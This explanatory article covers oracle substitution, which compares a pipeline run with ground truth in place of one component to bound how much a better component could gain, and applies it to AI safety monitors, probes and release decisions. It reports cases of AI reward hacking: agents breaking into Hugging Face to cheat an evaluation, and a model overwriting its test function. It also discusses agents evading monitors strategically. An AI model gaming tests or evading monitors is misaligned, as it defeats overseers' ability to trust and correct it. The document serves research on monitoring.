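# Oracle substitution: using ground truth to bound what AI safety research can gain

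## What is oracle substitution, and what does it promise?

Oracle substitution estimates how much a system could gain from a better version of one of its parts. An experimenter runs the system as it is, runs it again with the correct answer in place of that part's output, and compares the results. Machine-learning engineers have long used this comparison to decide which part of a product to work on. In AI safety, the part might be a detector of deception, a system that monitors an AI agent for sabotage, or the label used in training to mark an answer as good or bad. People who use the method there are often deciding where years of research should go.

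"Oracle" here means a source of correct answers. It does not mean a question-answering AI, or the interpretability tools described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal workings.

### Basic terms

A pipeline is a system whose parts pass outputs to one another, and a component is any part that can be replaced. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that the company uses to monitor internal use of its models. Its layers, from bottom to top, are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

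A monitor is any system that flags bad behaviour by a model. A probe is a way to build one with little compute. It is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra compute is for running the probe. Their probes, built at Google DeepMind, screen users' requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe alone classifies requests with very high or very low scores, and the rest go to a full language model. The probe and the language model together form a pipeline with two components.

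Some monitors check for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) opens with a case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

Ground truth is the correct value of what a component estimates. For a monitor, that is whether each action was harmful. The end metric measures how well the whole pipeline achieves its purpose, which may not improve when a component becomes more accurate. For example, a far more accurate monitor won't reduce the number of incidents if nobody acts on its flags.

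A full experiment has three runs. In the baseline run, the pipeline uses its current component. In the oracle run, ground truth replaces it. In the floor run, the component is missing or gives random output, which shows how much the current one already contributes. Headroom is the end metric in the oracle run minus that in the baseline run.

### A monitor and a reviewer

Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a test. A monitor flags 60 of them. A reviewer examines everything the monitor flags and stops 80% of the flagged harmful actions, so the pipeline stops 48. This is the baseline run, and the end metric is the number of harmful actions stopped.

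In the oracle run, the experimenter already knows which actions are harmful and passes all 100 to the reviewer, who again stops 80%. The pipeline therefore stops 80, and the monitor's headroom is 80 − 48 = 32. In the floor run, there is no monitor, so the reviewer sees nothing and stops nothing. A monitor that flagged one action in ten at random would pass about 10 harmful actions to the reviewer, who would stop about 8.

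The arithmetic fits in one line. If t is the monitor's true positive rate, the share of harmful actions that it flags, and r is the share of those that the reviewer stops, then

stopped = 100 × t × r.

With r at 0.8, each ten points of true positive rate are worth eight more stopped actions. Since t cannot exceed 1, no monitor can lift the total above 80 while the reviewer stays as it is. The other 20 harmful actions get through after the monitor has done its job. (This takes for granted that the reviewer is as good with the 40 newly flagged actions as with the original 60, which an experimenter would have to check.)

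*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a real pipeline of this shape, in which a language model reads the sessions of OpenAI's coding agents after they have ended and sends suspicious ones to people for review. "Actions stopped" would be the wrong end metric here, because the monitor sees the actions only after the session is over. An experimenter would have to count something else, perhaps incidents that the reviewers found and followed up, and the same monitor's headroom could be quite different under that metric.

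### Where the method comes from

The computer scientist Andrew Ng taught this method to machine learning students as "ceiling analysis". His lecture *Ceiling Analysis* uses the example of a program that reads text in photographs. The program finds the regions that contain text, cuts them into characters and recognises each character. In the lecture's invented figures, it gets 72% of characters right. If someone marks the text regions in the test images by hand and feeds those marks to the next stage, accuracy rises to 89%. Adding correct character boundaries raises it to 90%, and adding the correct characters raises it to 100% by definition. Because each step keeps the earlier corrections, only the 17-point gain from finding text is headroom in the sense defined above. The one-point gain from cutting out characters correctly is what that component adds once text detection is already perfect.

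Ng also gives a real example, in which two engineers on a computer-vision team spent about 18 months on better ways to remove the background from images. The work probably produced a research paper, but the team found that it made hardly any difference to the application. An afternoon of hand-labelling might have warned them. Ng's slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, also include the counterpart of the floor run, which Ng calls ablative analysis. In the slides' example, removing the components of a good spam filter one at a time lowers its accuracy from 99.9% to 94%.

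Computer-vision researchers arrived at a similar experiment by having people do part of a program's work. Parikh and Zitnick's *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010) had compared people with machines to learn which of those three factors accounts for the human advantage. Their *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011) examined the stages of a program that finds people in photographs by detecting body parts, scoring their spatial arrangement and discarding duplicate detections. Parikh and Zitnick had ten crowd workers label each small image patch, shown out of context, as head, torso, leg and so on. The researchers then passed these labels to the program's later stages in place of its own.

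On the harder of two image sets, the fully automatic program had an average precision of 0.46, where 1 is perfect detection. Part detection was its weakest stage. Having humans detect the parts added up to 0.24, depending on how the other stages were done. Having humans handle context and duplicates added up to 0.15, and having them judge spatial arrangement made no consistent difference.

Parikh and Zitnick called their estimates of possible improvement lower bounds, whereas the ceiling-analysis lecture describes an upper bound. Crowd workers get distracted and make mistakes, so a perfect part detector might have added more than 0.24. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick also require that people see exactly the information that the machine component sees. If a person achieves a gain under that rule, some component could in principle achieve it too. Ground truth doesn't guarantee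 this, because the correct answer may contain information that is missing from the component's input.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a procedure for repairing a working product, an image-captioning system. People found 57.8% of its captions satisfactory. When crowd workers corrected the system's list of detected objects and activities, the share rose to 68.0%. Correcting the language model instead raised it only to 59.3%, while having people choose among the system's ten best captions raised it to 73.6%. The designers had wrongly expected the visual detector to matter more than the final choice of caption. Even the most expensive series of corrections, covering all three components on 1,000 images, cost only $1,850.

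### Why it attracts people who choose research

Nushi and colleagues also suggested what they called component prototyping, in which people simulate the output of a component that is still too difficult or expensive to build. This use is most of the method's appeal in AI safety. Nobody has a reliable detector of deception or knows how long one would take to develop. But researchers can build a test environment in which they know the answer because they set up the test themselves, and can study now how much a perfect detector would help there.

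*Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how little this can require. The researchers trained a small language model to write code in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let the model overwrite the function that tested its solutions. They kept the full set of real tests, so they could tell whether each solution solved the problem or only passed a test the model had written. They used this knowledge as a perfect monitor during training, but acknowledge that no such monitor is available in many real cases of reward hacking.

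A gain near zero from an oracle can end a line of work immediately. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) studied a router, a component that decides, for each question, how a language model should use a set of updated facts. The researchers tried every available action on 1,689 questions and recorded which ones worked, instead of improving the router further. An oracle router that always picked the best action scored 0.7874, and a fixed one-line rule scored the same, so a better router could not have beaten that rule on those benchmarks.

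The gap is much larger in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026), which tests models on a task that spans several images. Giving the models verified information about what the images contained raised accuracy by an average of 54.6 percentage points across three models. The gain was 36.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 75.0 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

For someone dividing up a research budget, zero headroom is more decisive than large headroom. If the bound holds, zero headroom means that a better component cannot improve that pipeline. Large headroom leaves improvement possible, but it doesn't show how hard a better component would be to build, or whether anyone can build one. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, includes a run in which the agent learns in advance which files matter. It calls this run a "diagnostic upper bound", not a proposal for how to deploy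 the agent.

### Three claims of rising strength

Readers can easily draw conclusions of very different strength from the result that a perfect monitor stops 80 harmful actions instead of 48.

The weakest claim is about this component in this fixed pipeline. If the reviewer works exactly as now, no monitor will get the total above 80. Let M(c, d) be the end metric with component c and downstream parts d, which use the component's output. Let c* be ground truth and d₀ the downstream parts as they are now. The claim is that M(c, d₀) ≤ M(c*, d₀) for every possible c. An oracle run measures M(c*, d₀) directly.

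The oracle run does not establish the stronger claim that no monitor will get the total above 80 even when everything downstream has been re-tuned in the best way to suit it. Suppose that the present monitor overwhelms the reviewer with false alarms. A perfect monitor raises none, and a reviewer with new instructions and more time per case might stop 95% of harmful actions instead of 80%. The ceiling for the re-tuned pipeline would then be 95. This ceiling is the maximum of M(c*, d) over all d, which can never be lower than M(c*, d₀) and may be much higher.

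*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) includes an example where this distinction changes the conclusion. One component of a modular financial agent gave poor estimates of whether the market was in a boom or a crisis. Replacing those estimates with the true state changed the final score by 0.04, well within the noise, so the component had no measurable headroom with the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The researchers did not conclude that better estimates were worthless, because the next component made so little use of them. Even when given the true state, it reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between boom and crisis. Better estimates might improve the score if the pipeline were repaired.

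The strongest claim is that research on monitors will never lead to more than 32 further stopped actions. This is the claim that matters to a funder, and it is the furthest from what the experiment measured. Research into a component can have benefits that the end metric doesn't measure. When Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and a language model only for the doubtful ones, the combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. A count of stopped actions would have reflected the small gain in accuracy but not the saving, which is a large part of the reason to work on probes.

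The teaching example already moves from the weakest claim to the strongest. *Ceiling Analysis* finds that perfect character boundaries add one point, then advises that "no matter how much time" a team spends on them, the upside is probably small. This is sensible for a team with a fixed product and a deadline, since the rest of the program will be much the same next month. But a research programme on monitors has to last for years, and the reviewers, the agents being monitored and the pipeline will all change in that time.

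## When is a result with ground truth a true upper bound?

Treating an oracle run as an upper bound relies on the principle that more information never lowers the best performance a decision-maker can achieve. This principle is provable, but an oracle run measures the performance of one particular pipeline, which may not make the best use of the information.

### The best result that information allows

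*Verify Claims, Not Scores*, the study of a modular financial agent, supplies a convenient notation. Let I be the information that a decision-maker has, and A the set of available actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action from A using only what is in I. If J(π) is the end metric that policy π achieves, then

J*(I, A) = the highest J(π) over all policies π that use only I and act only in A.

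J* cannot fall when I grows. Take any policy that works with a smaller body of information, I₁. Someone with a larger body, I₂, can follow the same policy and ignore the rest. Every policy available with I₁ is therefore also available with I₂, and the best of a larger collection is at least as good as the best of a smaller one:

if I₁ ⊆ I₂, then J*(I₁, A) ≤ J*(I₂, A).

The same argument works for A, because nobody has to use an extra action. Headroom therefore depends on both the information and the available actions, as in the financial agent's case, where perfect knowledge of the market was worth more when the agent had more portfolios to choose from.

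A pipeline with component c and downstream parts d is just one policy among many. Write I_c for the information that c provides and I* for ground truth. Then

M(c, d) ≤ J*(I_c, A) ≤ J*(I*, A).

This holds for every real component and every arrangement of the downstream parts, so J*(I*, A) is a true upper bound. An oracle run keeps the current downstream parts, so it reaches that bound only if they use ground truth as well as any downstream parts could.

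### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can either release it or withhold it. The model is unsafe with probability 0.1. Releasing an unsafe model costs 100, withholding a safe one costs 5, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. (The end metric is now a cost, so lower is better and the inequalities above turn round.)

Without further information, releasing costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average and withholding costs 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the developer withholds. A developer who knew the truth would withhold unsafe models and release safe ones, at no cost. The truth is therefore worth 4.5. Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If θ is the unknown state of the world, here "safe" or "unsafe", d is a decision and L(d, θ) is the resulting loss, then

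EVPI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E[min_d L(d, θ)],

where E is the average over everything that is still uncertain. In the first term, the decision-maker has to pick one decision for all cases. In the second, they learn θ first and pick the best decision for each case.

The developer now has a probe that flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows how often each combination occurs and how much each choice would add to the average loss.

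| Probe result | Unsafe | Safe | Cost if released | Cost if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.08 | 0.09 | 8.00 | 0.45 |
| No flag | 0.02 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 4.05 |

Withholding flagged models and releasing the others gives a lower loss of 0.45 + 2.00 = 2.45. The probe therefore reduces the loss by 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05. A perfect probe would eliminate the remaining 2.45, which is the headroom. Most of that comes from unsafe models that the current probe misses. Raising its true positive rate from 80% to 90% would reduce the loss by 1.00, while halving its false positives would reduce it by less than 0.23.

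The same probe can be worthless in a slightly different decision. At these costs, the developer should release a model if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. An unflagged model has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, so the developer should release it. But if releasing an unsafe model cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%, and the developer would withhold unflagged models too. The probe would be just as accurate, but its value would be zero because it would not change any decision. The headroom would then be the full 4.5.

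### Why no real probe can beat the truth

The argument so far has a gap. The proof about J* covers a person who has extra information and ignores it, but someone who is given the truth instead of a probe's output can't recover that output by ignoring part of the truth. A developer who knows that a model is unsafe still doesn't know whether a faulty probe would have flagged it.

The developer can close this gap by adding random errors to the ground truth. They flag each unsafe model with probability 0.8 and each safe model with probability 0.1. These random flags have the same error rates as the probe, so any plan based on the probe would do equally well, on average, with the flags instead. Knowing the truth is therefore at least as good as having the probe.

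Statisticians call a blurred signal a garbling of the original. We can write a signal as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each output, so that every row adds up to 1. The probe's table has the rows (0.8, 0.2) for unsafe models and (0.1, 0.9) for safe ones. Signal P is a garbling of signal Q if P = QK for some table K whose rows also add up to 1 and whose entries are the chances of turning each output of Q into each output of P. Ground truth gives each state its own output with probability 1, so its table is the identity matrix, and multiplying that by any table gives the same table back. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses this to show that every signal about θ is a garbling of the truth about θ.

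The ordering of signals by garbling is named after the statistician David Blackwell, whose work on it began with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions: (1) P is a garbling of Q; (2) every strategy achievable with P is achievable with Q; and (3) every decision-maker who maximises expected utility does at least as well with Q as with P, whatever their prior beliefs and losses.

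The blurring argument proves that the first condition implies the other two. The converse is harder to prove, because it requires showing that if P is not a garbling of Q, then P is more useful than Q for some decision. The textbook's proof is geometric. The patterns of behaviour achievable with Q form a convex set. If P makes a pattern outside that set achievable, a plane can separate that pattern from the set, and the plane's direction gives the payoffs for a decision in which P does better.

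Which of two real components is better often depends on the losses assigned to each kind of error. For example, a more cautious probe than the first might flag 60% of unsafe models and only 1% of safe ones. In the release decision above, its average loss is about 4.05, against 2.45 for the first probe. If the loss from withholding a safe model were 50 instead of 5, the cautious probe would be better, at 4.45 against 6.50. Neither probe is a garbling of the other. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with only two possible states, the false positive and false negative rates are enough to settle such comparisons. Ground truth gives zero loss in both versions of the decision, and it beats both probes whatever losses are assigned to the errors. An experimenter can therefore be sure that the truth is the best signal about θ without knowing those losses, but needs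 them to calculate how much better it is.

The blurring argument can also give a lower ceiling. A probe computes its output from the model's activations, so the output is a garbling of the activations, and no probe can beat the best possible reading of them. If that reading flagged 95% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones, the expected loss would be 0.59, and research on probes could gain at most 1.86 of the 2.45 in headroom. The ceiling from ground truth would still be valid, but looser. It is usually the one researchers can measure, since nobody knows how good the best possible reading is.

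### Perfect information about one part

An oracle usually supplies the truth about one matter and leaves other things uncertain. The matching quantity is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. If φ is the part of θ that the decision-maker learns, then

EVPPI(φ) = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_φ[min_d E[L(d, θ) | φ]].

The first term is the same as for EVPI. The second is the lowest average loss the decision-maker can achieve by choosing a decision after learning φ, averaged over the possible values of φ. EVPPI can't exceed EVPI, since φ is only part of θ.

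For example, suppose the 10% of models that are unsafe fall into two groups: 6% of all models are deceptive, and another 4% are honest but have safeguards that users can break. A developer with a perfect deception detector and nothing else withholds the deceptive models. Releasing the others adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 to the average cost and withholding them adds 4.5, so the developer releases them. The average cost falls from 4.5 to 4, so the detector's EVPPI is 0.5.

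A perfect test of safeguards has an EVPPI of zero on its own. The developer would withhold the models that failed, but the deceptive models would still be among those that passed. Releasing them all would incur a loss of 6, so the developer would still withhold everything. With both instruments the loss falls to zero, so the pair is worth 4.5.

Health economists have used these quantities for decades to decide which research to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes EVPPI as the maximum expected benefit from further research on one input to a model. It also defines the expected value of sample information, the expected gain from one particular study with a limited sample. The probe's 2.05 is a value of this kind. An analyst can scale a study's value to the number of people affected and compare it with the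 study's cost. If the study costs more than the scaled EVPPI of the input it examines, its expected benefit is less than its cost.

The ceiling can be low even when much is uncertain. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that raise the EVPPI of an input: how uncertain it is, how strongly it affects the outcome and how close the choice is between the options. In the paper's illustrative model of breast-cancer treatment, one option already had a 99.5% chance of being the more cost-effective. Removing all the uncertainty in the model was worth only 3.37 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) per year, for 24,799 new patients a year.

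Oracle substitution in AI safety follows the logic of these bounds but uses a different calculation. The formulas for EVPI and EVPPI take a minimum over all decisions, which assumes that someone makes the best choice after learning the truth. In an oracle run, the reviewer or the release team does whatever it normally does. The run therefore does not require a mathematical model of the whole system, but its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

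### Five conditions for a true bound

The best-known proof that free information is always worth having comes from the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Good's proof assumes that people maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability, that the observation is free, and that it has no effect on the events that decide the outcome.

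*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* denies that the theorem's conclusion always holds and examines what the proof assumes. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a developer who can say only that the chance of an unsafe model is between 1% and 30%. These objections affect whether a real decision-maker will choose the best policy. They do not affect the proof about J*, which concerns only which policies exist.

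An oracle run needs assumptions of the same kind, and some more of its own. Its result is a true upper bound on what better versions of a component can achieve if:

1. the oracle conveys everything useful that any real component could convey;
2. the downstream parts make the best use of what they receive;
3. nobody changes their behaviour in response to the new component;
4. the other components stay as they are;
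5. the end metric and the test cases represent deployment.

Under Blackwell's ordering, the truth about θ is at least as informative as any signal about θ. But a real component may also carry information about something else that matters, and then the truth about θ may not bound the component's value. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) includes this limit in its definition of EVPPI(φ), the expected value of partial perfect information about φ. EVPPI(φ) is an upper bound only for data that inform φ alone. Someone who already knew φ would learn nothing about the other unknowns from such data.

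A yes-or-no label therefore can't be treated as the best possible output of a monitor whose scores also reflect severity. Suppose that 10 of 100 harmful actions are catastrophic and a reviewer has time to examine only 10. If an oracle marks all 100 as harmful, the reviewer has to choose at random and will find one catastrophic action on average. An imperfect monitor that ranks actions by severity could put most of the catastrophic ones among the 10 reviewed. To get a true upper bound, the experimenter can have the oracle supply the true severity too, or limit the claim to monitors that output only yes or no.

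If the downstream parts use ground truth badly, the oracle run underestimates the possible gain, so its result is not a true upper bound. For example, a release team that has grown used to false alarms might ignore half of all flags. Even with a perfect probe, this team's average cost would be 5, because half of the unsafe models would still be released. With the present probe, the average cost would be only 2.45 if the team acted on every flag. The team could therefore do much better than the supposed limit by changing its habits, without improving the probe.

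A result with ground truth may not be an upper bound even for the same unchanged pipeline, because the downstream parts can be badly matched to the true values. Suppose a monitor overstates every risk score by ten points, and the reviewer has learned to subtract ten. Given the true scores, the reviewer will still subtract ten and so underestimate every risk. The oracle run then does worse than the baseline run with the biased monitor.

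An oracle can also be beaten because it is optimised for the wrong goal. In one experiment in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, the end metric was the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility. The baseline agent scored 0.465. A reference policy with access to the true market state, and a separate portfolio for each state, scored 1.023. But the agent's own optimiser scored 1.141 when given clean historical returns from the matching market state instead of the agent's forecasts. Its gain over the baseline was 121% of the reference policy's gain. The reference policy had perfect information about the market state, but it balanced returns against risk by a different rule from the optimiser's. The paper therefore calls it a reference policy and not an upper bound.

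An oracle run usually reuses cases collected under the old component, so it leaves out every effect that the new component has on the people or models it observes, including strategic evasion by a model under surveillance. The calculations above also leave out these effects, because they hold the probability of an unsafe model at 0.1 whatever probe the developer has.

Results can be better than the bound if the agent changes its behavior in response to the monitor. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 60% of harmful actions and the reviewer stops 80% of those. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions, 52 get through, and a perfect monitor would cut this to 20. But if the agent learns about the existing monitor and attempts only 30, about 16 get through. That is fewer than the supposed minimum of 20, even though the monitor hasn't improved.

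Economists have studied the same effect in employment. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* sets out a model by Bengt Holmström in which a manager judges a worker's ability from a noisy measure of performance, and the worker puts in effort to look more able. In equilibrium, effort equals v/(v + n), where v is the variance of ability and n is the variance of the noise. Effort is 0.5 when the two are equal and rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. An analyst who gave the manager a perfect measure but held effort at 0.5 would therefore miss the increase in effort that the better measure causes.

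A bound on one component assumes that the others keep their present quality. This allows re-tuning the downstream parts to use the new information well, but not giving them new information or abilities of their own. In the release decision with two kinds of fault, the test of safeguards has no headroom by itself, but it is worth 4 once the developer has a perfect deception detector. A funder who rejected the test for lack of headroom would have made a mistake if someone else was already close to detecting deception.

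In the breast-cancer model of Glynn and colleagues, for example, only two inputs had any value on their own: the effect of more intensive treatment on local recurrence, worth 0.36 quality-adjusted life years per year, and the effect of a new type of treatment, worth 0.19. Together they were worth 2.41, more than four times the sum. Adding a third input, which was worth nothing by itself, brought the total to nearly the full 3.37. Glynn and colleagues therefore rank inputs one step at a time instead of by their separate values. They choose the most valuable input, recalculate the value of each of the others as if that one were known, and repeat.

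Researchers also have to decide what counts as one component. In a model of air pollution, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues treat the four numbers that describe how stroke risk rises with exposure as a single unit, because almost any new data would improve all four. Four separate ceilings would not be very informative about the value of such research. Separate ceilings for two probes would have the same problem if one advance in interpretability would improve both.

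A bound applies only to the metric and the mix of cases in the experiment. Suppose only 1% of the models in a test set are unsafe. Releasing every model causes an average loss of 1, so a perfect probe can reduce the loss by at most 1. If 10% of models are unsafe in deployment, the ordinary probe, with its 80% true positive rate, reduces the average loss by 2.05, about twice the upper bound from the test.

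Health economists qualify EVPI in a similar way. Glynn and colleagues call it an upper bound on the value of further research given the uncertainty that the model describes, and warn that a model may leave some uncertainty out. Their example holds the duration of the treatment effect fixed, so any real doubt about that duration adds nothing to the calculated 3.37, although a study that settled it might be valuable. A safety experiment likewise misses any kind of harm that its designers didn't put into the test, because its ground truth covers only the cases they thought to include.

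## How is the experiment run, and how precise is its answer?

Whether the result is a true upper bound depends partly on choices the experimenter makes before the oracle run, such as what the oracle may output and what counts as success. The run also covers a limited number of cases. If a perfect monitor stops 32 more harmful actions in one test, it might stop 36 more in another test of the same kind, so the first result doesn't show that no monitor could add more than 32.

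### The steps in order

An experimenter who wants a bound would proceed as follows.

1. Choose the end metric before looking at any results.
2. Define what the component outputs, and when. A monitor may produce a yes or no, a score or a written explanation, and it may have to do so before an action takes effect. The oracle must keep to the same format and the same deadline.
3. Obtain ground truth in that format. Researchers who planted the bad behaviour themselves already have it. Others have to pay people to label the cases.
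4. Do the baseline, oracle and floor runs on the same cases.
5. Re-tune the downstream parts to suit ground truth, using cases kept apart from the test, and run the pipeline again.
6. Add errors to the ground truth at several rates, and run the pipeline with each of these degraded oracles. The results show how good a component has to be before it is worth having, which is also how researchers have studied imperfect monitors in safety training.
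7. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training and sampling. Use each seed for both the baseline run and the oracle run, so that the two form a pair.
8. Report the average headroom together with an upper confidence limit, a figure that the true headroom is unlikely to exceed.

The baseline needs the same re-tuning as the oracle run. In the earlier example, re-tuning the reviewer to suit a perfect monitor raised the total from 80 stopped actions to 95. If re-tuning also raised the share of flagged harmful actions stopped with the present monitor from 80% to 90%, that pipeline would stop 54 actions instead of 48, and the headroom would be 41. Comparing 95 with the original 48 would overstate the headroom by six actions, which the present pipeline could stop with re-tuning alone.

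### A worked case: captions for photographs

Nushi and colleagues carried out the central steps on their image-captioning system, which has three components. A visual detector lists the objects and activities in a photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 common words. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, builds likely sentences from this list and passes on the best 500. A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and chooses one as the caption.

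Crowd workers rated the captions of 1,000 photographs from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5. Workers then corrected each component's output. For the detector, they added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, without seeing the photograph, and the researchers deleted those sentences. For the reranker, they picked up to three of its top ten captions, and the caption with the most votes replaced its output. The researchers fed each set of corrections back into the running system and had workers rate the new captions.

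| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

Contrary to the designers' expectations, correcting the reranker helped most, partly because the reranker comes last. If its ten best captions include a better one, choosing it improves the output directly, whereas a corrected word list still has to pass through the language model. The joint gain of 29.1 points is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 27.5.

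These figures compare three repairs that differ in scope. The workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but could not write new ones, so a better language model might gain more than 1.5 points. The reranker's corrections covered only ten captions out of a possible 500. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers judged that none of the ten captions fitted, so choosing a different one of them could not have helped.

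Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Workers corrected the list, but the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original. Correcting only the detector's activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven photographs that could be chance. Correcting only its objects raised the share to 69.1%, more than correcting both did. One reason correcting activities did not help was that the language model could not always make a sensible sentence from a correct activity and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

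The vocabulary also limited what the corrections could do. "Guitar" was not among the 1,000 words, so even after the correction the system could not produce a satisfactory caption for a photograph of one. The result is fair if the question is about better detectors with the same vocabulary. To study detectors with a larger vocabulary, an experimenter would need to change the format for both the oracle and the parts that receive its output.

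The choice of end metric mattered too. Nushi and colleagues also calculated BLEU-4, an automatic score based on the four-word sequences that a caption shares with human-written captions. Correcting the detector raised BLEU-4 only from 0.294 to 0.295, although people found ten more captions in every hundred satisfactory. A team that relied on BLEU-4 would have concluded that correcting the detector barely improves the captions.

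### Choosing before or after seeing the answers

An oracle may produce output in the right format and still use information that the real component would not have in time. Suppose a company can send each question to one of ten language models, each of which answers a particular question correctly 10% of the time. A router has to choose a model before any of them answers, so even the best possible router is right only 10% of the time. Benchmarks often compare routers with an oracle that is given every model's answer and counts as right if any of them is correct. If the models' errors are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65.1%, but no router can gain any of the apparent 55 points of headroom.

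Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two ceilings. If p_m is the probability that model m answers the question correctly, then

R = max_m p_m is the ceiling for anyone who must choose one model beforehand, and

U = 1 − ∏_m (1 − p_m) is the ceiling for someone who chooses afterwards, if errors are independent.

Without independence, the individual success rates don't determine what a hindsight oracle would score. This second ceiling can lie anywhere from R to the sum of the p_m, capped at 1. In the example, it would be 10% if all ten models were right on the same occasions, and 100% if no two were ever right together.

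The difference was much smaller in real data. Chen analysed 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ceiling was 82.7% for choosing beforehand and 87.8% for choosing afterwards, assuming independence. On the mathematics sets MATH-500 and GSM8K, the differences were 3.5 and 0.4 percentage points. Choosing afterwards added little because on most questions at least one model was right all 30 times.

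The result also depended on how Chen marked the answers. The GPQA difference ranged from 5.1 to 6.6 points across three automatic marking rules. Two people then judged each of 30 sampled GPQA answers against the reference answer, and reached the same definite verdict on only 11. All 11 verdicts matched the main marking rule, but the other 19 answers remained unsettled, so ground truth can be uncertain even where an answer key exists.

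Reaching the fairer ceiling, which is for choosing a model beforehand, would still require knowing every model's success rate on every question. The best single model scored 50.4% on GPQA-Diamond, 32 points below that ceiling. On 100 held-out MATH-500 questions, a simple router that Chen built scored 79.7%, slightly less than the 80.0% from always using one model. The ceiling on those questions was 85.0% for choosing beforehand and 88.3% for choosing with hindsight. The router fell 8.6 points short of the hindsight ceiling, but a router that must commit to one model could not have gained 3.3 of those points.

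### Why the best of several estimates is too high

Another problem is that the estimated ceiling for choosing beforehand tends to be too high. The experimenter doesn't know each model's true success rate, so they estimate it from a sample and take the highest estimate. Some models will score above their true rates by chance, and the highest estimate is likely to come from one of them. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

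In the example with ten equal models, the true ceiling is 10%. If the experimenter records 30 independent answers from each model, the estimated ceiling, which is the highest observed success rate, averages about 19%. With only one answer from each, every observed rate is 0 or 100%, and the estimate averages 65.1%. The experimenter therefore can't use a single round of answers to distinguish choosing a model beforehand from choosing one with hindsight.

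For M models with k independent answers each, Chen shows that the average overestimate of R is at most √(ln M / (2k)). For 11 models and 30 answers each, this bound is 20 points, which is too loose to use as a correction. It is more practical to choose the best model on half of the answers and score it on the other half, which gives 10% on average in the example. Since the chosen model may not be the best, this estimate tends to be too low when the models differ. The true ceiling lies between the average results of the two methods.

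The same problem arises when an oracle picks the best moment in a training run. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write programs, in ten rounds of up to 20 steps each. The model often improved during a round and then got worse. Over five runs, its final success rate averaged 11.8%, while a hindsight oracle that picked the best step of each run would have scored 37.8%. Part of that difference is luck, because the highest point in a noisy series tends to be an overestimate.

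Lin also replayed the recorded runs with a rule that uses only information available at the time and stops a round after three declines in a row. The replay gave 34.2%. When Lin trained the model with a related rule, which set each round's length based on when the previous round had peaked, the final success rate was 22.2%. The comparison is rough because the rules differ. But a replay also can't show how stopping one round early changes the next, which is a reason to prefer a live oracle run wherever one is feasible.

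### Perfect answer-checkers

A system can legitimately choose its answer in hindsight, after making several attempts, when something can check the answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A perfect checker would find a successful attempt whenever there is one, so this probability is the ceiling for any method of choosing among the k attempts.

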